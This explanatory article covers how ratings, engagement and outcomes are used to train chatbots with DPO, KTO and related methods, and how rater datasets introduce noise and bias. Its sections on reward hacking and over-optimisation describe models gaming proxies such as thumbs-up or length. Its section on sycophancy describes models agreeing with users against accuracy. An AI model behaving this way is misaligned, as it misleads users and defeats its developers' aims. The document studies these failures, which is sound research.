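# Human ratings, engagement and outcomes as preference signals for training dialogue models

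## How ratings, reactions and outcomes become training data

Preference optimisation trains a chatbot on judgements that one reply was better than another. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. After that, the developer trains it on pairs of replies to the same conversation, with the better reply in each pair marked. This makes the model more likely to write replies like the marked ones and less likely to write replies like the others.

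The mathematics is the same wherever the scores come from, so what the chatbot becomes good at depends largely on their source. Developers and researchers have used scores from paid raters, from users of live products, and from records of what people did after the conversation.

### One pair of replies, three possible judges

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that 2x + 6 = 20 has the solution x = 13, and asks whether that is right. The chatbot might answer with a full solution: "Not quite. Subtract 6 from both sides to get 2x = 14, so x = 7." Or it might answer with a question: "Not quite. What do you get if you put 13 back into the left-hand side?" If one answer is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", the two form a preference pair.

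Those labels can come from a paid rater, the student or a later outcome. A rater comparing both replies would quite likely pick the full solution, because it is correct and complete. The student might also give the full solution a thumbs-up, since it gets the homework finished. Or a developer could wait and see whether the student solves the next equation alone, and by that measure the question might be the better reply.

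A human-rated signal is a judgement by someone asked to compare or score replies. Signals from ordinary use include user reactions (a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or emoji that the user chooses to give) and engagement measures, which record how much people use the chatbot, such as the length of conversations or the number of return visits. An outcome signal is a record or prediction of what a person does, learns or feels as a result of a conversation.

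"Outcome" here means an effect on a person. Developers also train models on the results of automated checks, in which a program verifies the model's answer to a maths problem or runs the code it wrote. A full solution with the correct answer, x = 7, would pass such a check whether or not the student learned anything.

Language models now do much of the rating. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, most popular datasets for preference training consist of a strong model's ratings of other models' outputs. These ratings are used in place of human ones and have their own biases, such as one toward long answers.

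### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

To train on a pair, a developer needs a formula that connects the labels to the model's probabilities. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score, the reward r, and that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

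P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and a reply three points ahead wins 95% of the time.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses this formula to train a separate reward model, which predicts how a rater or user would respond to a reply. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get a higher predicted reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage.

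Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal: the highest average reward, minus β times the distance from the reference model. (The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.) This goal has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward of a reply as β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the conversation. Bradley-Terry compares two replies to the same conversation, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, and a developer can compute it from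 the model's own probabilities:

loss = −ln σ(β × (h(chosen) − h(rejected))), where h(y) = ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

- x is the conversation so far, and y is a reply to it.
- π(y | x) is the probability of that reply under the model in training, and π₀(y | x) its probability under the reference model.
- h is the log-ratio of the two. It is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
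- β sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference. A small β leaves it free to move a long way.

The margin is the whole product inside σ. If β = 0.1 and training has raised the chosen reply's log-ratio to +2 (about seven times as likely as before) and lowered the rejected reply's to −1 (about a third as likely), the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.57, the model's implied probability that the chosen reply is preferred is 57%, and the loss is −ln 0.57, or about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the loss was 0.69.

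The size of each training step depends on how wrong the model is about the pair. At a margin of 0.3, the weight on the pair is σ(−0.3), about 0.43. At a margin of −3, where the model has the order badly backwards, the weight is 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could ruin the model's output. But the weighting also makes DPO train hardest on pairs with the wrong label, because they look the same as pairs the model has got wrong.

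DPO became popular because it needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, and developers still use it. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the late-2025 models whose developers used DPO or a closely related method. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

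### KTO: learning from a single thumb

DPO needs two replies with a verdict between them. Yet most feedback in practice, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, consists of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply with no counterpart. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for data of this kind. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Each reply gets its own loss:

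for a good reply: loss = λ(good) × (1 − σ(β × (h − z₀)))

for a bad reply: loss = λ(bad) × (1 − σ(β × (z₀ − h)))

Here h is the same log-ratio as before, and the two λs are weights the developer sets. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. A good reply lowers the loss only if its likelihood rises by more than this general drift. If the model makes good replies more likely through a crude change that also shifts everything else, z₀ rises too and the gain disappears.

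The weights can compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad ratings. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a weight of 1 on the bad replies and between 10 and 15 on the good ones. This gives the good replies equal or slightly more total weight, which is unexpected in a method named after a theory of loss aversion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* presents the stronger push from a thumbs-down as the central idea. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that giving the bad replies more total weight generally led to worse benchmark scores, though they suggest it may suit tasks such as preventing toxic replies.

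In two tests, KTO, which learns from single marks, at least kept up with DPO while using far less data. In the first, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters trained with KTO beat a DPO model trained on all the pairs, even after researchers removed up to 90% of the good examples from the KTO data. In the second, they trained Mistral-7B with KTO on only one reply per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. It won 63% of comparisons with a set of baseline answers, against 60% for DPO, a difference well within the margin of error. But the researchers made most of these single labels by splitting up comparisons that people had already made, whereas a live user who clicks a thumbs-up has usually never seen an alternative.

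### The missing comparison

Live data nearly always have this gap. The student above received only one reply, so nobody knows what effect the other would have had. Even a log of a million conversations would contain only one half of each preference pair. There are four ways to address this problem, and each relies on an assumption that could be wrong.

The product can show two replies and ask the user to choose. This assumes that people can tell which reply is better by reading them, and it asks for a rating from someone who is in a hurry to do something else. The method does not work for outcomes, because the conversation continues from only one of the replies, and a student who has read both has learned from both.

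A developer can simulate both continuations with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. The simulator continues the conversation from each reply, and the developer compares how the two conversations end. This produces a complete pair at low cost, but it assumes that the simulator responds as a real person would, even to kinds of reply that no real person has yet received.

Another option is to train a reward model on the logged replies and what followed them, have the chatbot write several new replies to one conversation, and pair a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, built pairs from single scores in this way, using a classifier to score how positive the continuations of film reviews were. The classifier was their definition of success, so it could not be mistaken about it. With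 live users, the score is a guess about how someone would have reacted to a reply that nobody saw. The reward model may also have learned which conversations tend to go well, and credited the replies that happened to appear in them. (The same scores can serve without any further training of the chatbot, by picking the best of several candidate replies as the user waits, known as best-of-N selection.)

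Lastly, a developer can accept the data as they are and use KTO. This assumes that a mark means the same thing in every conversation. Effects that depend only on the conversation, such as the user's mood, the topic or the difficulty of the question, cancel out in a preference pair but remain in single marks. A generous user approves of everything, and a user may give a thumbs-down to any reply that contains bad news. The reference point z₀ does not correct for this, since KTO as implemented computes one value for a whole batch of unrelated conversations. Most users also never leave a mark, so the data come from a self-selected minority.

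### Weak signals and noisy labels

Even a complete pair may provide very little training signal if the preference is close to even. If many raters compare the same two replies and 70% favour one of them, the DPO loss is lowest where σ(margin) equals 0.7, so the ideal margin is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If the signal is instead a distant outcome, such as whether the student passes an exam at the end of term, and it favours the same reply 52% of the time, the ideal margin is ln(0.52/0.48), about 0.08. With β at 0.1, training on the raters' preferences would multiply the odds of the better reply over the worse one by nearly 5,000, while training on the exam results would slightly more than double them.

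The weak signal is also harder to detect. If 100 labels split 70 to 30, opposing labels cancel and leave a net 40 in the right direction, while a 52 to 48 split leaves only 4. About 24 comparisons are enough to reduce ordinary sampling error to 20 percentage points, but reducing it to 2 points, the entire effect in the exam example, takes about 2,400. The reply may still have been important to the student, since an exam result depends on many replies and on much outside the chatbot. Dividing the credit among single replies is a separate problem.

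Plain DPO does not account for how strong a preference was, though raters can often report this. Those who compared replies for Meta's Llama 2, for example, could mark one as "significantly better" or only "negligibly better". Amini and colleagues modified DPO to require a larger margin when the preference is stronger, and in their experiments this helped most when there were few pairs.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish two kinds of noise in preference labels. Labels may be wrong, as when a rater clicks the wrong button, or uncertain, because the two replies are close. They cite findings that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, are noise. Their main theorem shows that if good and bad replies are easy to tell apart and there are enough examples, the trained model still ranks new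 pairs almost perfectly as the share of flipped labels approaches one half. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between that share and one half, so a gap one-tenth the size requires about a hundred times the data. The number also rises steeply when good and bad replies overlap.

The theorem covers random errors, which average out. If a signal is systematically wrong, more data reinforces the error.

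The ideal margins of 0.85 and 0.08 hold only if the data contain many votes on the same pair, and real datasets mostly contain one vote per pair. For a single vote, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.31 at a margin of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that recording one label per pair in effect treats the preference as certain. The ideal gap in reward is then infinite, and the model overfits whatever the value of β. It can therefore learn a strong preference from a vote that was nearly a coin toss. In practice, overfitting is limited because what the model learns from one pair carries over to others, but a large model can still memorise the labels with enough passes over the same data.

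According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Mohammad Azar and colleagues traced the problem to DPO's lack of a separate reward model, which smooths over odd labels. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets a finite target, 1/(2β), for the difference between the log-ratios and penalises the model for missing it in either direction. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO could avoid doing so. Another remedy is to soften the labels. *C2-DPO* (2025) treats DPO as a classifier whose labels are always 1 and 0, and notes that intermediate values have proved useful when the preference is in doubt. If a developer assumes that 30% of labels are wrong and softens them to match, the best margin is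 again 0.85, even with one vote per pair.

KTO learns little from examples that are very hard to fit. When a reply with a thumbs-up sits far below the reference point, at β × (h − z₀) = −5, its gradient weight under KTO is less than 3% of the maximum, whereas DPO's weight at a margin of −5 is 99% of its maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage when feedback is noisy, because such examples may well be mislabeled. They concede that these examples may instead be correct and needed by the model, and they recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions.

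### Proxies, reward hacking and over-optimisation

A thumbs-up is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a developer uses in place of what matters, such as whether the reply helped. Reward hacking means raising the measured signal without serving the purpose it stood for. For example, a tutor chatbot could collect thumbs-up from grateful students by handing over every solution. This problem is separate from noise, because even a model fitted perfectly to unlimited data would still predict what earns a thumbs-up rather than whether the reply helped.

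*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the standard early experiment on over-optimisation. The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained a second reward model on its labels, and then optimised against the second model. Too much optimisation lowers the gold score, which is what over-optimisation means here. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

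DPO is prone to over-optimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method at seven settings of β. As the models moved away from the reference model, quality as judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. Where β constrained them least, the models peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. Over-optimisation was worst in the smallest model and milder with IPO than with the other two methods. Many models had learned to use length as an easy proxy for quality, but penalising length did not eliminate over-optimisation.

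Part of the explanation is that the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected replies. As Lambert notes, the probability of the chosen reply can fall during training as long as that of the rejected reply falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to other replies. Rafailov et al. (2024) give an example with one prompt and three possible replies. The data contain two contradictory votes, one for A over B and one for B over A, and C never appears. A model that splits its answers evenly between A and B has the lowest possible loss, and so does a model that always answers C. Weak signals produce contradictory votes like these, so training on them can make replies that nobody judged more likely.

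These were small models, but the pattern has persisted. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO models that produce overlong text full of meaningless repetition. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated replies. With DPO, all three models' win rates against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best one, so the measure that developers most naturally watch is a poor guide to when to stop training.

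Their remedy is to split the data, train a separate model on each part, and favour replies to which all of the models assign high probability. This gives little weight to a reply that looks good only because of a quirk in one part of the data. On Llama 3, the method won 76% of comparisons with the starting model, against 71% and 70% for two earlier remedies, and its win rate levelled off instead of collapsing as DPO's had.

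Over-optimisation can be avoided, at least in some settings. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), models trained with repeated rounds of DPO on improved replies kept their scores on tests of maths, general knowledge and truthfulness, and the paper reports no consistent sign of reward hacking. Those tests are better at detecting a loss of ability than a habit of flattering the judge. The models did worse when the replies stayed fixed from round to round, which is consistent with stale data being part of the problem. Holding the model close to its starting point may only postpone over-optimisation. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, in reasoning models, conservative training on a fixed dataset makes reward hacking worse once the model starts learning from fresh feedback.

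## Datasets of comparisons by recruited raters

Datasets of human comparisons differ a good deal in who the raters are, what instructions they get and which replies they see, and these differences affect the models trained on the data.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is the historical starting point. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. Crowdworkers, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, chatted with Anthropic's models about any task they liked. At each turn the worker saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. Workers largely decided for themselves what counted as helpful. In a separate set of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful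 of the two.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, objected to treating such workers as generic humans. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including British and American samples matched to census data, and linked each person's ratings to a survey of their background and values. Participants wrote their own prompts, but the researchers asked that two of their six conversations be about their values and two about something controversial. Participants rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what made a reply good.

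The chipmaker NVIDIA took nearly the opposite approach with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It took prompts from collections of real ChatGPT conversations and hired raters with relevant qualifications: a degree for science questions, work experience for programming, and fluency for other languages. Three to five raters judged each pair of responses under detailed guidelines and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use a language model.

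Meta's Community Alignment dataset again collected personal preferences, on a larger scale. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, told raters in five countries to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company might value. One model wrote all the replies, under instructions to make them represent diverse values.

| | HH-RLHF (2022) | PRISM (2024) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Community Alignment (2025) |
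|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 crowdworkers, mainly in the US; 28 of them did most of the work | 1,500 crowdworkers from around the world | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, many of them specialists | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Instructions | Pick the more helpful and honest reply (or, when provoking harm, the more harmful one) | Rate by personal taste | Follow detailed guidelines, with extra rules for code and for languages | Give your own opinion only |
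| Who wrote the prompts | The raters | The raters | Users of ChatGPT | Partly the raters, partly the researchers with a model's help |
| Source of replies | Anthropic models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | 21 models | 17 models, two different ones per pair | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Scale | One of two | Slider from 1 to 100, with the number hidden | −3 to 3, without a zero | Best of four |
| Size | About 162,000 comparisons | 27,172 sets of replies, with 68,371 ratings | 40,476 pairs | 233,319 comparisons |
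| Languages | English | Almost all English | English and 13 others | English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi |
| Agreement between raters | About 63%, between workers and Anthropic researchers | Not directly measurable, with one rater per prompt | Weighted kappa of 0.89, after removal of outliers | Measurable on 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each |

### How far raters agree

The two agreement figures in the table are not comparable. Bai and colleagues checked about 320 pairs themselves and made the same choice as the crowdworkers 63% of the time, which they called poor; chance would give 50%. They had spot-checked the writing of the most productive workers, about 20 people who supplied 80% of the data, instead of screening workers for the quality of their choices. They expected people who write well to also judge well. A reward model trained on the workers' choices matched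 the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, presumably because training on many people's choices averages out some individual errors.

The raters' scores in HelpSteer3-Preference have a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The figure is high partly because Wang and colleagues computed it after removing the scores that disagreed most. For each pair of responses, they kept only the three scores closest to one another, so 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2 became 3, 2 and 2. If those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the pair. Strict recruitment probably also contributed to the high figure.

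Removing outliers makes sense when there is a right answer and they missed it, but on a matter of taste or values it removes the people who disagree. Kirk and colleagues looked for near-identical prompts from different participants in PRISM and found several, including "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious people. Participants' preferences still differed when the prompts were effectively the same.

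Low agreement can mean careless raters or real differences of opinion, and a dataset with one rater per prompt gives no way to tell which. Community Alignment can help because at least ten people judged the same four replies for each of its 2,582 shared prompts.

### Expert raters, guidelines and personal taste

Hiring experts to compare replies may produce better reward models. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on several datasets, starting each time from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested how often each one scored a correct reply above an incorrect one. The model trained on the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference did so 79.9% of the time on the RM-Bench benchmark and 73.7% of the time on JudgeBench. Models trained on three earlier datasets scored between 74% and 77% on RM-Bench and between 65% and 69% on JudgeBench.

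That is a clear gain, but expertise may not be the whole cause. The earlier datasets also had different prompts and replies, and language models supplied some of the labels in two of them. A clean test would give the same pairs to experts and to a crowd.

The guidelines also affect the trained model, which will favour whatever the raters were told to reward. NVIDIA's programming raters had to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on their ratings scored just 54.8% at picking out correct code in the coding part of JudgeBench, where chance is 50%. Wang and colleagues point out that these benchmarks measure only correctness, while working programmers also care about readable code.

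The company managing the raters may also affect their scores. In the English parts of the dataset, where Scale AI supplied the raters, scores cluster around "better" for one reply or the other, while in the other languages, where a firm called Translated supplied them, scores cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI's training encouraged raters to give more decisive scores, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the replies.

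When ratings reflect personal taste, the results depend on who the raters are. Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by participants' ratings. A small Llama model fell seven places when they counted only participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. They also simulated panels of participants who choose one model for everybody. Panels of ten were more likely than panels of a hundred to pick a model that the wider population liked less. A panel of a hundred white Americans did at least as well for the population on average as a representative panel, but left non-white participants worse off.

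These panels chose among finished models, so the experiment does not show the effect of training a new model on each panel's ratings. It does suggest a limit to what one model can achieve, since participants in the American sample picked even the most popular model only 45% of the time when its reply was an option. Training on everyone's pairs together weights each person's preferences by the number of pairs they supplied, so in HH-RLHF a few dozen workers largely decided the outcome.

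### Near-identical and varied replies

A rater can choose only from the replies shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes two secular replies, a rater who would prefer a religious one cannot express that preference by choosing between them.

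To find out how common the problem is, they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among replies selected to express different values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or economic security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, almost all the models' replies favored secular reasoning and self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Even when the researchers sampled four replies from one model, in 60% to 80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values or an emphasis on security.

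The 41% figure probably understates how popular the models are, because it excludes every case in which a participant picked the fourth option, an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3. Americans picked that reply 61% of the time and Indians 35%, both well above the 25% expected by chance. Many people seem content with the default, and the difficulty is learning what the others prefer.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask one model for four replies at once that represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. They tested it on PRISM's prompts with three sets of replies: ordinary samples from one model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and replies from negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always prefers the reply closer to a given value, and they trained two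 Llama models on its choices with DPO. They then measured how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model's replies to the original model's.

With traditional values as the target, the smaller Llama model won 49% of comparisons after training on ordinary samples, 56% with replies from 21 models, and 81% with the varied set. Across all four values and both models, the varied set produced win rates between 64% and 96%, while PRISM's original replies never produced one above 63%. In one run with a small β, the larger model began to end its replies by counting "1, 2, 3" or repeating itself, a failure familiar from over-optimisation, and the researchers had to raise β fourfold.

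GPT-4o both chose the replies and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied replies let training recover a preference that ordinary samples hide. It does not show whether real people would like the resulting models better.

Variety in the replies can also be harmful. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) trained small models with DPO on pairs from different sources, using a reward model to pick the winner. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters started with a 12.6% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. It reached 22.4% when both replies in each pair were its own, but only 14.1% when one came from a Gemma model and the other from a Mistral model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Llama pairs used the best and worst of five replies, while the Gemma and Mistral pairs used the only reply from each model. Replies from two models differ in many ways unrelated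 to quality, and a model trained with DPO learns those differences too. Huang and Goyal recommend pairs with a large gap in quality but few other differences.

The two findings are compatible. Zhang and colleagues varied the values in replies, which they wanted the model to learn, whereas much of the variation in Huang and Goyal's mixed pairs was in style, which they did not want the model to learn.

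### Single replies and whole conversations

All four datasets include conversations of several turns, but raters compared two or more versions of the next reply rather than complete conversations.

In HH-RLHF, the worker's choice determined how the conversation continued. Helpful conversations therefore tended to improve from turn to turn, while those meant to provoke harm got worse. Bai and colleagues came to regret collecting comparisons between bad replies and worse ones, which they believe made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Such data is useful for studying misbehaviour but is a poor way to teach a model what it should do.

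PRISM participants compared responses from up to four models in the first turn. In each later turn, they saw two samples from their favourite model. These samples were more alike in style and content and received closer ratings, so the later turns give a weaker preference signal.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters judge only the last reply. To avoid using text from ChatGPT, the researchers had other models rewrite the chatbot's earlier turns, so a user's follow-up question responds to a message that the rater never saw. The follow-up may still be good enough for judging the final reply, but it is weak evidence of how a real user would have reacted to the rewritten conversation.

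PRISM participants commented on each conversation as a whole, in 29 words on average, but standard DPO doesn't use such comments. A model trained on the ratings learns which reply looks best when read, because even careful raters judge a reply before they know its consequences.

### Length, formatting and confidence

The best measurements of style bias in HelpSteer3-Preference come from reward models trained on it. RM-Bench contains short and long versions of the same correct and incorrect replies. When both replies were short, the reward model trained on the English data preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time. When only the incorrect reply was long, this fell to 59.8%. Adding headings, bold type and lists to the long incorrect reply lowered it to 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

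A reward model trained on the other languages was much steadier, going from 84.7% to 78.3% and then 76.7%, so a bias toward length is not inevitable in data from human raters. But when Wang and colleagues used the two reward models to train chatbots, the English one, which had the stronger bias, gave better results. It raised the starting model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. The English data include science and programming, which may explain much of the difference. Another possible reason is that a language model scores the answers on Arena Hard, and such judges often favour long and well-formatted answers.

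PRISM's designers tried to keep length from affecting the ratings by telling the models to stay within 50 words, but participants still gave higher scores to replies with more characters. They also gave higher scores to replies that used numbered points or ended with a question, and lower scores to those with line breaks, refusals or phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

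Raters' bias toward confident replies is harder to remove than their bias toward long ones, because they have to check the facts to notice that a confident reply is wrong. Although Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The reward model made its worst mistakes on pairs that set an admission of not knowing against a polished but misleading answer. For a question about American presidential elections, it strongly preferred a reply stating that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270. The researchers had written these test replies by hand, and the reward model had been trained only on model-written text, so it may make such mistakes less often in normal use.

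### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that human ratings encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. They labelled pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF with 23 features, such as whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply raters preferred. The model was right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, raters favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs.

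This result is hard to interpret because users are often right, and a reply that agrees with a correct statement is a good reply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated valid claims from invalid ones, using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, compared with 1.5 points in Community Alignment.

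In HH-RLHF, the gap in favour of agreement was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but 3.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, the gap for wrong moral or personal claims was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the reply that pushed back. In public votes on the website Chatbot Arena, the gap for these claims was 23.4 points.

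Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the choice of raters may explain such differences, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the generation of models that produced the replies. They think a danger remains in data where most users are right, because raters who reward agreement for good reasons may still teach the model to favor agreement itself.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models, using three tests. In all nine comparisons, models that had learned only from example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

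This is good evidence against preference training as the main cause in these models, but it does not rule out human raters as a cause. The example answers came largely from stronger models that had themselves had preference training and could have passed on habits learned from it. At least one of the three families, Olmo 3, also relied on pairs labelled by models. In all three, the chosen replies still scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones on a measure based on the models' internal activity.

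### Pairs labelled by a model or a rule: Olmo 3

Many open training recipes no longer use human comparisons, which are slow and expensive to collect and were of uneven quality in early datasets. According to Wang and colleagues, the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets use GPT-4 as a rater because it was better than poorly supervised crowdworkers.

A developer can also label comparisons without a judge. If one model is known to be stronger than another, a rule can always mark the stronger model's reply as chosen. This is called delta learning because the useful information is in the difference (the delta) between the replies, so neither reply has to be especially good.

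*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how the models' developers used the idea. They had model-written answers that no longer provided a useful training signal on their own, so they paired them with much worse ones to create a contrast that DPO could learn from. The resulting dataset, Dolci Think DPO, improved the model on a wide range of benchmarks. This use of preference training differs from Anthropic's in 2022 because it aims to make the model more capable and has little to do with what people like.

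*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a weakness of the rule mathematically. Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in 80% of its replies and the weak model in 30%. Someone could then identify the chosen reply 75% of the time by picking the one with bullet points, and guessing at random when both or neither have them.

- Only the chosen reply has them in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and the guess is right.
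- Both replies or neither have them in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of pairs, and a coin toss is right in half of these, or 19%.

The total accuracy is 75%. In general, it is one half plus half the difference between the two models' rates. A model in training can learn the same shortcut, and more data will not remove it, because every new pair comes from the same two models. With a larger pool of models, the model that uses more bullet points wins some pairs and loses others, so the shortcut becomes less reliable, though it remains if stronger models generally use more bullet points.

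Curci and colleagues tested this on an earlier, smaller Olmo model with 1 billion parameters. Training on its original preference data, which contained replies from many models judged by a language model, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When they replaced those replies with ones from a single strong model and a single weak one, the average change across several such pairs was −0.1 points. Huang and Goyal saw a similar result when they always marked the Gemma reply as chosen and the Mistral reply as rejected. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 14.2% to 10.3% on AlpacaEval, and the trained models picked up stylistic habits such as using emojis.

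These experiments used small models and mostly applied the rule alone. Olmo 3's developers combined the rule with pairs from a language-model judge and found, as Curci and colleagues note, that each added something the other lacked. Even without a judge, using more models to write the replies also recovered part of the loss in most of the models that Curci and colleagues tested.

Length can also be a shortcut, and a common way to control for it is to change the loss. In ordinary DPO, the log-ratio of a reply is a sum over all its tokens (words or parts of words), so a long reply can build up a large value from many tiny changes. The length-normalised version, which Curci and colleagues used, divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the reply. If training has raised the log-ratio of a 100-token reply by 5 and that of a 400-token reply by 20, both increases now count as 0.05 per token.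 This reduces the bias but cannot correct the labels, so if the chosen reply is almost always the longer one, the model can still learn that longer is better.

### What is lost when no person compares

A model's labels can only be as good as the model. GPT-4 picks the right reply 86% of the time on RewardBench, an older test for reward models, and it tends to prefer its own replies and those of models trained to write like it. A dataset labeled only by GPT-4 passes these errors on to models trained on it. In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models available for the job.

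The strong-over-weak rule can move a model toward the way the stronger model already writes, but it cannot record that people would have preferred something else. If every current model gives the grieving user a secular reply, the rule will mark one secular reply as better than another, and the data won't show that many users wanted a different kind. The rule also can't capture disagreement between users, since it produces the same label for all of them.

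Replacing human raters with language models does not remove the pull toward agreement either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had language models grade replies for qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on the grades. It wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained under instructions that played these qualities down. The researchers had picked qualities they expected to have this effect. When they chose qualities at random, wrongful agreement increased in some cases and decreased in others.

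## Public votes: Chatbot Arena and Reddit

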